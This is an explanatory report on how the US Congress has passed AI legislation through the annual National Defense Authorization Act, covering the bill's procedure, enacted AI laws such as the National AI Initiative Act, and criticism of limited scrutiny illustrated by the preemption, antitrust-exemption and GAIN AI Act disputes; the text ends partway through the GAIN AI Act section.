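# The National Defense Authorization Act as a route for US federal AI law: record and criticism

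## What makes the defense bill "must-pass" and why AI bills are attached to it

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law in which the US Congress sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. The act for fiscal year 2026 (the FY2026 NDAA), which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, was the 65th in a row (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). Since 2020, Congress has passed much of its legislation on artificial intelligence as part of the NDAA, including some that does not concern the armed forces, such as a law in the FY2021 act to coordinate civilian AI research.

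A standalone bill is one that each chamber considers and votes on by itself. A rider is a provision that members attach to a bill whose main subject is something else. The bill that carries the rider is its vehicle, and sponsors choose one they think is likely to pass. The best vehicle is a must-pass bill, one that people in Washington expect Congress to enact every year because leaders of both parties think failing to pass it would do too much harm.

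### Permission and money

An authorization is legal permission for a program or a level of spending. The NDAA gives that permission to the Defense Department, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programs and some smaller defense activities. The FY2025 act ran to 794 pages and authorized $883.7 billion, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The act did not provide that money, which comes from separate appropriations acts written by different committees.

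Chuzi (2020), in *Defense Lawmaking*, gives a small example of the gap. In 2017 a standalone bill proposed a Defense Department cybersecurity scholarship program. The Senate Armed Services Committee put the program into that year's NDAA, with permission to spend $10 million, and the appropriators then provided $5 million. Money for an AI program created in the NDAA may likewise come later, in a smaller amount, or not at all. Other provisions depend less on the appropriators. A ban on buying something takes effect without new money, and so does a reporting requirement, which obliges an agency to send Congress a report or briefing by a set date.

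Congress devised this two-step process in the nineteenth century partly to get rid of riders. Members had been adding controversial items to spending bills, which had to pass, so both chambers adopted rules requiring a prior authorization. Members now attach riders to the defense bill, which is itself an authorization bill.

### How far "must-pass" is true

Chuzi shows that the federal statute that seems to make the NDAA legally necessary has no practical force. The statute, 10 U.S.C. 114, forbids appropriations for the armed forces unless a law has specifically authorized them, but one Congress cannot bind a later one, and a newer appropriation overrides the older rule. Congress routinely funds other parts of government without current authorization. For fiscal year 2020, it appropriated about $332 billion under expired authorizations. As of 2020, it had not passed a full authorization bill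 for the State Department since 2002 or a standalone one for foreign aid since 1985, and both continued.

So the Pentagon would stay open without an NDAA. The reverse happened for FY2025, when Congress enacted an NDAA but no regular defense appropriation. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, this was the first time in history that the military spent a whole year on a continuing resolution, a stopgap that extends earlier funding.

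Without a new NDAA, some military construction and special pay would stop. The act authorizes military construction project by project, as the Congressional Research Service's *Military Construction* (2019) explains, and the FY2026 act covered $19.737 billion of construction and family housing, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). When Trump vetoed the FY2021 bill in December 2020, Tiron's *Trump Defense Veto Puts Munition Security, Health Funds at Risk* reported that almost $6 billion of new construction was at stake. Certain kinds of pay also depend on renewal. Air & Space Forces Magazine listed combat pay and hardship duty pay among them in 2016, and Defense Daily's *Force-shaping Special Pays, Bonuses to Expire Dec. 31* gave the deadline as the end of the calendar year. Yet Defense Daily also wrote that passing the bill each year has "little practical impact" on the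 department. Ordinary operations would continue while bonuses and new buildings waited, and Congress could presumably authorize those with a much shorter bill. Congress already tolerates delay. Since fiscal year 1977, the act has become law an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, and the FY2026 act became law 78 days in.

Congress keeps up the streak mostly out of custom, and also because voting down a bill that authorizes troops' pay would be embarrassing. Chuzi, who interviewed a senator, congressional staff and a lobbyist, credits bipartisan habits, close work between the committees' staffs, the committees' focus on a single bill, and a willingness to take procedural shortcuts. The custom is strong, as Congress showed when it overrode the 2020 veto.

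Passing the defense bill has also become harder. The House committee approved the FY2027 bill 44–12 and the Senate committee approved it 18–9, compared with 55–2 and 26–1 the year before. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records the floor votes that followed. On June 30, 2026, the House voted down the rule for debating the bill, 198–224. It adopted a second rule in July by three votes and passed the bill 216–212, with a separate and contested bill on voter eligibility added to the text. In the Senate, a motion to start debate failed despite a 50–46 majority because it needed three-fifths. In October the Senate still had only a committee version, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compared with the House bill in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Negotiators had not finished by early December, and no law requires them to. The voter bill also suggests a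 limit to attaching other legislation to the defense bill, since every contested addition makes it a little less certain to pass.

### The FY2026 bill, step by step

The calendar and votes below come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). Different people can add or remove an AI provision at each stage.

The executive branch can shape the bill early, because the Defense Department sends Congress packages of legislative proposals with the budget. The House Armed Services Committee counted 30 administration proposals in the final FY2026 text, as well as all or parts of 15 executive orders.

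The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill 26–1 on July 9, 2025. The chair, Roger Wicker, controlled the draft, and members could amend it. But the full committee met in closed session, so outsiders could not watch it add or remove AI provisions.

The House Armed Services Committee followed on July 15, approving its version 55–2. Much of AI policy falls to other committees of jurisdiction, meaning the committees formally responsible for a subject. A member whose amendment touches another committee's subject typically needs a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to have the bill referred there. A chair who dislikes an AI rider can hold it up by declining to write the letter. The AI provisions that the law firm Mintz (2025) described in the House version at this point needed little consent from other committees. They included surveys of military uses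 of AI and the integration of software for autonomous systems.

The Rules Committee decides which amendments House members may offer on the floor. It sometimes allows hundreds, and the House adopts many of them in batches. The House passed its bill on September 10, by 231–196. The Senate took up its own bill on September 4 and passed it on October 9, by 77–20, after Wicker offered a substitute containing the committee's text and additional provisions. Senators usually arrange amendments by unanimous consent, so any one of them has some power to obstruct. Most who want something added therefore aim for the manager's package, a set of amendments that the leaders of the responsible committee agree on and the chamber adopts together. The package for the FY2025 bill held 93 amendments, according to Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024). One came from Chuck Schumer,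 then the majority leader, and would have set up a center for AI-enabled weapons.

The final negotiation then merges the House and Senate bills into one text. Traditionally, this happens in a conference committee, whose members each chamber formally appoints. Congress did not use one for FY2022, FY2023, FY2025 or FY2026. Instead, the leaders of the two Armed Services committees worked out the text themselves. They normally ask the leaders of a committee of jurisdiction to agree before adding a rider on its subject. They can drop a provision that one chamber passed. They can also add one that neither passed, because the rules that confine a formal conference to the matters in dispute do not apply to informal talks. Lobbyists know that these leaders decide, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to four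 people, the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees.

The negotiated text came out on December 7 (December 8 according to the Congressional Research Service) as an amendment to an unrelated Senate bill, S. 1071. Members could then, in practice, only accept or reject the whole text. The House accepted it on December 10 by 312–112, and the Senate agreed without changes on December 17 by 77–20. The president, who also can only accept or reject the whole bill, signed it the next day. Readers can find dropped AI provisions in the explanatory statement published with the final text. A companion *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that such statements list the "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted."

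### The case for using a vehicle

In July 2024 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican and co-chair of the Senate AI Caucus, told Axios (2024), "I don't see a megabill coming in on AI." He expected Congress to write AI law committee by committee and pass it inside other bills.

Floor time is scarce. Members introduced 7,532 bills in the Congress of 1997–99, in a decade when a typical two-year Congress enacted about four hundred. AI bills faced this shortage in September 2024, when the session was nearly over. Mintz's *Senator Rounds (R-SD) Unveils Five AI Bills for Congress to Consider* (2024) counted Rounds's five new bills and ten other bipartisan AI bills that had advanced to the full Senate in August. The scarcity is partly a choice, since party leaders decide what reaches the floor, but it still constrains sponsors whose bills the leaders have not chosen.

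Few bills are sure to pass. Axios described the NDAA that autumn as "one of the only vehicles available" for policy before the Congress ended. The decline of other authorization bills leaves fewer options, because members cannot attach provisions to a State Department or foreign aid bill that never comes up. The main alternative is the omnibus appropriations bill, which combines many spending bills. Reynolds and Hanson (2023) studied the non-spending laws inside those packages to understand how Congress now legislates.

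AI falls under many committees. In remarks that September, reported by Burgan for the trade outlet MeriTalk, Senator Rounds named Rules, Homeland Security, Armed Services, Appropriations and Banking as sources of AI legislation. He offered one of his own AI proposals as an amendment to the NDAA, although it had nothing to do with defense. It would have required the Federal Reserve and other financial regulators to report to Congress on how they use AI.

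Together, these claims explain why a sponsor looks for another bill to carry a proposal. They also fit the findings of *Hitching a Ride* (Krutz 2001), a study of omnibus bills, which are very long bills that combine measures from several policy areas. Each has a widely supported core that draws the attention, and leaders add other measures to it. Of 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered between 1979 and 1994, leaders attached 16 percent to an omnibus bill. Of those, 98 percent became law, compared with 28 percent of the rest.

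The gap overstates how much attachment helps a bill, because leaders pick what they attach and some of those bills would have passed anyway. The unattached group probably also includes bills whose sponsors tried and failed to get them attached. Krutz's statistical model of which bills get attached is more useful here. When a policy area was one standard deviation more fragmented among committees than average, the probability of attachment rose by up to 36 percentage points. This fits the argument that AI bills are attached because many committees share jurisdiction over AI. But a bill one standard deviation more prominent than average was up to 44 points less likely to be attached. Krutz's explanation is that members and presidents want their usual say over big measures, so leaders who slip them into a package risk a revolt or a veto. If the pattern holds for AI, a reporting requirement for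 bank regulators should be much easier to attach to the NDAA than a sweeping national AI statute.

Attaching a proposal to the defense bill puts it before the negotiators, but they can still reject it, even if it is modest. Lawmakers tried to add a range of AI measures to the FY2025 bill, and Axios (2024) reported that few survived into the negotiated text. An AI package that Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson had discussed for the end of that session never materialized.

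### Precedents outside AI

Congress used the defense bill this way long before it took up AI legislation. The Nunn-Lugar program, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons, is a partial precedent. An attempt to fund it through the defense authorization bill failed in 1991, and Congress passed it that year in a treaty implementation bill instead, but later NDAAs renewed and enlarged it. A clearer precedent is the FY2019 NDAA's ban on buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which applied to the whole federal government, not just the Pentagon. The FY2025 act extended further into civilian matters, authorizing over $3 billion to replace Chinese telecommunications equipment in US networks.

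Foreign security assistance shows how decades of legislating through the NDAA can change which department has authority over a subject. The State Department long handled this assistance, but as other foreign policy bills stopped passing, Congress wrote more and more of it into the NDAA, and authority moved toward the Defense Department. A former official of both departments told Chuzi that drafts from the Senate committee's staff always began with "the Secretary of Defense shall," and that the State Department would then ask for the Secretary of State to be named. The State Department often gave way, the official said, because a provision dropped from the NDAA was "not going anywhere."

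## What has become law through the defense bill, and what has passed on its own

### The FY2019 commission

The record starts with Section 1051 of the FY2019 NDAA, which Trump signed on August 13, 2018. It created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that could recommend policies but not impose them. The commission's task was to find ways of advancing AI to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States," in the words of the statute quoted by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020). C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) reported that the commission had 15 members from technology and defense, a budget of $10 million, and former Google chief Eric Schmidt as its chair.

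The proposal began as a standalone bill, H.R. 5356, dated March 20, 2018 (Bill Sponsor, *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018*, 2018). It became law less than five months later as part of the defense bill. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Elise Stefanik was the key lawmaker behind the provision. She chaired a House Armed Services subcommittee, so she was well placed to get it included.

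The commission's influence came mostly through later defense bills. When it closed in October 2021, more than 19 of its recommendations were in the FY2021 NDAA by its own count, ExecutiveGov reported, though some of those ideas also had other sponsors. The think tank CNAS (2021) found several of the commission's recommendations in the FY2022 act, and the FY2023 act required the White House budget office to consider one of the commission's papers by name.

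### The National AI Initiative Act

The largest AI law to pass through the defense bill came from the civilian committee with jurisdiction over it, which wanted it in the bill. Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Science Committee, introduced the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020) as H.R. 6216 on March 12, 2020. Representative Kendra Horn then offered a version as an amendment when House Armed Services drafted the FY2021 NDAA. Johnson and Lucas later called the result one of their committee's signature achievements and thanked Senate Commerce, Armed Services and other committees for their work on it (House Science Committee, 2020).

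Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, objecting that it did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post, and that it provided for renaming bases that honored Confederate officers. Neither objection concerned AI. Congress overrode the veto by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate (Inside Global Tech, 2021), and the AI act took effect on January 1, 2021. A standalone AI bill would not have faced that veto, but if the president had disliked it, it would not have had the support that overrode this one.

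The act is mainly about coordination and research. As codified in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), it requires the president to run a National AI Initiative and sets up three bodies to support it:

- an office in the White House science office, which serves as the point of contact for agencies, companies and universities;
- an interagency committee, which must write a strategic plan, update it at least every three years and report yearly to Congress on spending;
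- an outside advisory committee, with a subcommittee on law enforcement that considers matters such as bias in facial recognition.

It also directs the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund AI research, education and a network of research institutes, and creates programs at the Energy Department and the weather and ocean agency, NOAA. It authorized a total of about $6.3 billion for NSF, the Energy Department, NOAA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for fiscal years 2021 to 2025, three-quarters of it for NSF. Appropriators decided how much of this the agencies got.

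Nothing in the National AI Initiative Act regulates private companies. The Initiative may not direct intelligence operations, affect intelligence sources and methods, or change what is classified. NOAA may withhold models or data from its AI center on national security grounds.

The first of its two most important products is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. The U.S. Code gave NIST two years to work on a framework with standards and methods for judging whether AI systems are trustworthy and for reducing their risks. The framework had to define terms such as explainability, safety and bias in ways that apply across industries. Under the statute, the framework is "voluntary" and cannot require particular products. Even federal agencies have no general statutory duty to use it. Representative Ted Lieu's bill, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial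 Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), would create one.

The second product is a plan for a National AI Research Resource, a shared system that would give researchers computing power and data they could not afford alone. The act created a 12-member task force, not the resource itself. The task force was to study whether the country should have one, draw up a roadmap, and disband 90 days after its final report. NSF began a two-year pilot in January 2024, according to Axios (2024). Making the resource permanent in law required a separate bill, the CREATE AI Act, which has had much more trouble getting through Congress.

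The Initiative still has a legal basis in 2026 because the U.S. Code (2024) lists its end date as January 1, 2031. But its multiyear funding authorizations expired with fiscal year 2025. Agencies can still spend whatever appropriators give them, but they no longer have a funding target from Congress to cite.

### The Advancing American AI Act

The FY2023 NDAA addressed how the government itself uses AI. *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), found many AI provisions for both the Defense Department and civilian agencies. The main civilian part was the Advancing American AI Act, which Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman had introduced in 2021 as a standalone bill, S. 1353. Here too, the sponsors led the committee with jurisdiction over the bill. Peters then chaired the Senate committee responsible for government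 operations, and Portman was its senior Republican.

Most of the act's duties fall on the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The text, which the legal database behind AGORA's *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) reproduces, requires OMB to do four things:

- weigh the commission's paper, a 2020 executive order and the views of privacy and civil rights experts when it writes AI guidance for agencies;
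- develop, within a year, a way to make sure that government AI contracts address privacy, civil liberties, who owns the data, and the security of training data and algorithms;
- make each agency keep an inventory of its current and planned uses of AI, and publish it as far as practicable;
- choose four new uses of AI that link data across agencies, and start pilots of them.

The exemptions are wide. The inventory section does not apply to the Defense Department, so the public list omits the military's uses of AI even though the law passed in the defense bill. Nothing in the act applies to the intelligence agencies. Civilian agencies may leave sensitive law enforcement or national security information out of what they publish. The definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, and the act's examples are a word processor and map navigation. That distinction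 was easier to make in 2022 than it is now, when ordinary office software includes a chatbot.

The contract and pilot sections expire in December 2027, five years after enactment, and the inventory duty expires a few weeks later. All three were still in force in December 2026.

Agencies had reported more than 1,990 uses of AI by January 23, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The act is only partly responsible, because Trump's executive order of December 2020 had already required agencies to keep inventories. The National AI Initiative Act likewise gave a statutory basis to the administration's existing American AI Initiative, and a law on AI in government did the same for an AI center that the General Services Administration had opened in 2019.

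Putting an existing program into law may still matter when the presidency changes hands. OMB issued guidance on agencies' use of AI in March 2024, and later a memorandum on buying it. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main AI executive order, which ended a requirement that companies developing certain powerful models report on their training and testing. But on April 3 OMB replaced its two memoranda with new ones on the same subjects, and agencies kept reporting their uses of AI. The statutory duties probably help explain this, though the new administration also wanted agencies to adopt AI faster and had its own reasons to issue instructions. The law fixed the subjects of the guidance and left most of the content to the White House.

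### The FY2024 and FY2025 acts, and the package that failed

The next two defense bills did less for civilian AI policy. The FY2024 act, which Biden signed in December 2023, required the Defense Department to develop a "bug bounty" program that would pay outsiders to find flaws in the large AI models it was bringing into its operations. It also required a prize competition for technology that detects or watermarks AI-generated content.

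The FY2025 act required a pilot of AI software in military shipyards, depots and factories, and set up an AI Security Center in the National Security Agency, Axios reported. Its civilian technology provisions mainly concerned subjects other than AI, such as regional technology hubs, for which it authorized up to $500 million. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) observed that the AI provisions promote the government's use of AI for defense and do not substantially regulate it. It mistakenly calls them the first AI provisions that the 118th Congress (2023–25) passed. The same Congress had passed the FY2024 NDAA a year earlier, and in May 2024 an aviation law with provisions on AI and airport safety.

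In May 2024, after a series of closed forums with experts, a bipartisan Senate group led by Chuck Schumer published a roadmap for AI legislation. Schumer and Speaker Mike Johnson discussed an AI package to be attached to must-pass legislation after the November election. According to Axios (2024), Schumer told the Senate that he and Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the election.

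This account comes from one side, but it is plausible, since Republicans were about to control both chambers and the White House and could expect better terms in January. Schumer also said that talks with Johnson, a Republican, were continuing, so the complaint was about the Senate. Whatever the reason, the final NDAA did not authorize the research resource, which had support from both parties. A must-pass bill therefore does little for a proposal when one party's leaders would rather wait.

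### AI laws that took other routes

Congress has also passed AI laws as standalone bills. The IOGAN Act, which directs NSF and NIST to support research on detecting synthetic images and video, became law on December 23, 2020, the day of the NDAA veto. Another, the AI Training Act of 2022, requires OMB to provide AI training for officials who buy goods and services for the government.

The AI in Government Act passed days after the IOGAN Act, in a package of appropriations bills. It is the closest comparison to the Advancing American AI Act because both concern civilian agencies and rely on OMB. It required OMB to issue guidance on removing barriers to AI and on reducing discrimination and other unintended effects. OMB took more than three years to do so, and its March 2024 memorandum addressed both acts. For this kind of law, passing through the defense bill rather than another package seems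 to have made little difference to the outcome.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 is the main exception to the pattern of laws about agencies. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report. The House passed it 409–2. Congress can therefore impose AI-related duties on private companies through a standalone bill, at least on a subject that almost no member wants to vote against.

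Even wide support in one chamber is often not enough for a bill to become law. The Senate passed a children's online safety bill 91–3 in 2024, but it died in the House, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, passed the Senate in January 2026, and the August tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed no further step.

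| Measure | Route | Whom it binds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI (2018) | FY2019 NDAA | The commission itself | Recommendations, some of which entered later NDAAs; closed in 2021 |
| IOGAN Act (2020) | Standalone | NSF and NIST | Support for research on synthetic media |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | Appropriations package | OMB and the General Services Administration | OMB guidance in 2024, replaced in 2025 |
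| National AI Initiative Act (2021) | FY2021 NDAA | Federal science agencies and the White House science office | Voluntary NIST framework; plan for a research resource |
| AI Training Act (2022) | Standalone | OMB | Required AI training for procurement staff |
| Advancing American AI Act (2022) | FY2023 NDAA | OMB and civilian agencies | Public inventories; guidance on AI contracts |
| FY2024 AI provisions (2023) | FY2024 NDAA | Mainly the Defense Department | Required a bug bounty program and a prize competition |
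| FY2025 AI provisions (2024) | FY2025 NDAA | Mainly defense agencies | Required pilots and an AI Security Center |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Standalone | Individuals and online platforms | Criminal penalties; removal within 48 hours |
| CREATE AI Act | Standalone; left out of the FY2025 NDAA | NSF | House committee approval in 2024 and again in 2026 |

The CREATE AI Act would have been a modest addition to the record. It regulates no one, has sponsors from both parties and both chambers, and builds on a plan that Congress ordered. The House Science Committee approved it in September 2024 with eight other AI bills. After the NDAA negotiators left it out, the sponsors had to start again in the next Congress. The committee approved a new version on June 25, 2026, with nine other AI bills, according to Govly (2026). Congress had been willing to put a task force with a fixed end date into the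 defense bill, but not the permanent program that the task force was supposed to plan, and cost is one likely reason.

Other proposals were at an earlier stage that summer. On June 18, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill to add a center for AI research and evaluation to the National AI Initiative Act, and the House referred it to the Science Committee (wtfvote.us, *To amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, 2026). Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also had a draft AI bill that month, which would have no formal standing in Congress until a member introduced it or offered it as an amendment to another bill.

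### Why success rates mislead

Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nearly half of those laws consisted of AI provisions in defense authorization or appropriations acts. In the Congress of 2021–23, members introduced at least 75 bills that focused on AI or had AI provisions, and six became law. Since then, the number of proposals has grown while the number that pass has stayed low, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*.

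Six of the 75 bills became law, or 8 percent, compared with about 5 percent for bills on all subjects in the 1990s figures in the previous section. The comparison is rough, because the 75 include large bills with some AI provisions, and the six presumably include two NDAAs. Still, these figures do not show that AI bills are unusually likely to fail.

They are even less useful for comparing the NDAA with standalone bills. One problem is that a simple count treats a bill as a failure even if its substance became law through the NDAA. This happened with H.R. 5356, H.R. 6216 and S. 1353, none of which became law under its own number. The Bill Sponsor website tries to trace such cases by searching for sections that appear in more than one bill, but it finds only word-for-word matches, and negotiators usually change the wording.

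Counts of enacted laws are distorted in the opposite direction. Stanford HAI counts 25 AI-related laws in the United States from 2016 to 2025, and warns that an omnibus law with several AI provisions counts only once. The FY2021 NDAA, which contains the whole National AI Initiative Act as well as military AI provisions, therefore adds as much to the total as the IOGAN Act, which is a few pages long.

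Some of the proposals attached to the NDAA would have been easy to pass on their own, as with the omnibus bills that Krutz studied. A report requirement or a task force costs little, and few people object to it. In a review of AI proposals, George Washington University (2023) noted that most such provisions pass in packages and often do not need to be reintroduced. A bill to regulate companies is harder to attach, and its sponsor may not try.

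A success rate for the NDAA would also have to count failed attempts to attach AI proposals, and some of those attempts leave no public record, so it is safer to compare particular proposals. The histories of H.R. 5356, H.R. 6216 and S. 1353 suggest that the defense bill can quickly turn a bipartisan proposal into law if the right committee supports it. The first two took under ten months and the third about 20. The CREATE AI Act had similar backing but failed to get into the defense bill.

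## The objection that the route limits debate

Critics of making AI law through the defense bill often object to the procedure as well as to particular provisions. Their argument has four premises:

1. Each chamber votes on the final bill as one package, so members cannot reject an AI provision without rejecting everything else.
2. A few leaders settle the text of that package in private.
3. Those leaders can add a rider late, even if no committee has held a hearing on it and neither chamber has voted on it separately.
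4. A law that changes what companies, states or agencies may do deserves more scrutiny than that.

Critics conclude that Congress examines AI laws too little when it passes them through the NDAA. The rules do permit the practices they criticize, as the FY2026 negotiations showed. Defenders can still dispute how often AI provisions are added in these ways, and whether they would get more scrutiny outside the NDAA.

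### How much scrutiny the bill gets

House members had about three days to read the final FY2026 text before they voted on it. They could still vote no, and a narrow margin like the FY2027 bill's in the House gives leaders a reason to leave out anything that would lose them support. That protects members from provisions they know about and dislike, but it does little about a paragraph that nobody outside the negotiations has noticed in a bill of many hundreds of pages.

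The earlier stages are more open, at least in the House. Its Armed Services Committee debated the FY2027 bill for 14 hours in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate* (2026). Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) described politically charged arguments about the Iran war and Pentagon acquisition. Outsiders could follow the process through the committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page, which offers the chair's draft, seven subcommittee drafts, an amendment tracker and a video stream.

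But a committee can debate only the provisions before it, and riders on subjects that belong to other committees often come later, on the floor or in the final negotiation. Fourteen hours is also a short time to debate a bill that authorizes $1.15 trillion.

A better reply is that Congress may have seen a rider before it was added to the defense bill. The National AI Initiative Act, for example, had been public for more than nine months when it became law. The custom of asking the leaders of the responsible committee for consent is another check, but a weaker one than a hearing, because a chair can consent on behalf of the whole committee in private and without giving reasons. Earlier work on a bill also counts for less if negotiators later rewrite the text.

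Standalone bills do not always get a full debate either. The Senate passes many of them by unanimous consent, with no recorded vote. But their text is public and separate from other legislation, so an opponent knows what to object to.

Limited debate matters more for some provisions than for others. Few people lose anything if Congress orders a voluntary framework or an inventory of agencies' AI systems without a long debate, and most of the AI provisions that have become law through the NDAA are of this kind. Since 2025, though, members have tried to use the bill for proposals that would override state laws, restrict what chipmakers may sell, or change how antitrust law applies to AI companies. The table shows how much scrutiny four such attempts had received by early December 2026.

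| Proposal | Was the text public? | Had a committee considered it? | Did it get its own floor vote? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state AI laws (FY2026) | No | No committee action reported on the NDAA version | No, but the Senate had rejected an earlier moratorium 99–1 | Left out |
| GAIN AI Act, on chip sales (FY2026) | Yes | None reported | No, it passed the Senate inside the defense bill | Removed in the final negotiation |
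| Antitrust exemption for AI companies (FY2027) | Yes, in a House amendment and a standalone bill | None reported | None reported | Undecided |
| AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts (FY2027) | Earlier versions only | Yes, House Foreign Affairs approved versions of all three | None reported | Leaders reportedly agreed to include them; final text pending |

### Preemption of state AI laws

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In the first half of 2025, Republicans tried to use a moratorium in President Trump's tax bill to stop states from regulating AI. Microsoft and Meta were among the companies that wanted the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz worked out a softer version, but Blackburn backed out and joined Democrats on an amendment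 to remove the moratorium, as Andrews recounts in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. The Senate adopted that amendment 99–1 on July 1.

The moratorium was a rider on a very large bill, but it still got a separate vote because senators could offer amendments during an all-night session. Putting AI policy in a big package therefore does not by itself prevent a separate vote. Members lose that chance when leaders bring them a finished text they cannot amend.

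The second attempt came at that stage, in November, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to get preemption into the FY2026 NDAA. MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* reported that neither chamber's version contained it and that nobody had released a text or even a summary of its scope and duration. MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the measure and whose director called it "the worst kind of backroom politics." After the attempt failed, *Scalise* (2025), from the more neutral Broadband Breakfast, also reported that it was unclear what the text would have been.

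At the start of December, the White House and its allies were still pushing for the language, according to Everett's *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (2025). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, led the effort with support from Republican congressional leaders. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that members of the defense committees in both chambers resisted, and that some circulating drafts would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. Democrats, several Republican lawmakers and some governors opposed adding the language. On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it and said supporters were looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

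This is the critics' strongest example on procedure. Leaders were considering a measure that could have voided laws in many states. The public could not read it, and the Senate had rejected a similar measure almost unanimously five months earlier. The measure still failed, partly because the negotiation was private and the people who controlled the bill opposed it.

That is only partly reassuring. Opponents had not seen the text, but they could fight it because they had fought the same idea in the summer. By then, MacKenzie's group had helped organize more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators against it. A less well-known proposal added just as late would probably not face organized opposition.

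### The antitrust exemption

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so AI developers may worry that joint work on dangerous models could look like collusion. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue for a law to keep this worry from deterring legitimate cooperation.

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed such a law as an amendment to the House's FY2027 bill. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 18, would let companies exchange information and assistance in good faith about defined AI security risks, including help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control over an AI system, and theft of a model by a foreign adversary. It would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first notify the attorney general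 and the Federal Trade Commission.

Under the amendment's safeguards, a company that claims the exemption must prove its good faith, and the government can ask a court to stop an arrangement it considers anticompetitive. A critic could still object to other details. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, and the clause ruling out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts covers the exchange of information but not the joint delays. Anyone could raise these points in June because the text was public, but publication did not guarantee a vote.

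Senators were working on the same idea with less publicity. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), they had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, but the story came out only on September 17. By then, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had also introduced a standalone bill, on July 23. The announcement from Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage and quotes supporters as varied as Google, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the AI safety group Encode. It does not mention agreements to delay AI development, which were half of Latta's proposal.

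Those agreements became the controversial part. On September 15, as AI companies were warning about the dangers of their own technology, Cruz and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, rejected any antitrust exemption. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reposted Politico's account, in which Hawley asked whether the companies wanted to "collude together." The Trump administration was also hostile. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

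Critics of the route can fairly point out that senators had a version of the exemption in the defense legislation before most of the public argument over it, which turned out to be serious. The exemption may not become law. Reports in early December on what leaders had agreed to add to the final bill named three chip bills but not the exemption. Negotiators could still include it, but at least two senators have objected loudly and the White House does not seem to want it.

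### The GAIN AI Act

Leaders removed the GAIN AI Act from the bill, whereas the objection is usually about provisions they quietly add. The act would have required Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers to offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

The proposal was public, and both sides were lobbying over it by early September 2025. Supporters urged Senate leaders to make sure it advanced on the floor, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). It went into the Senate manager's package, and the Senate passed it with the rest of the defense bill in October.

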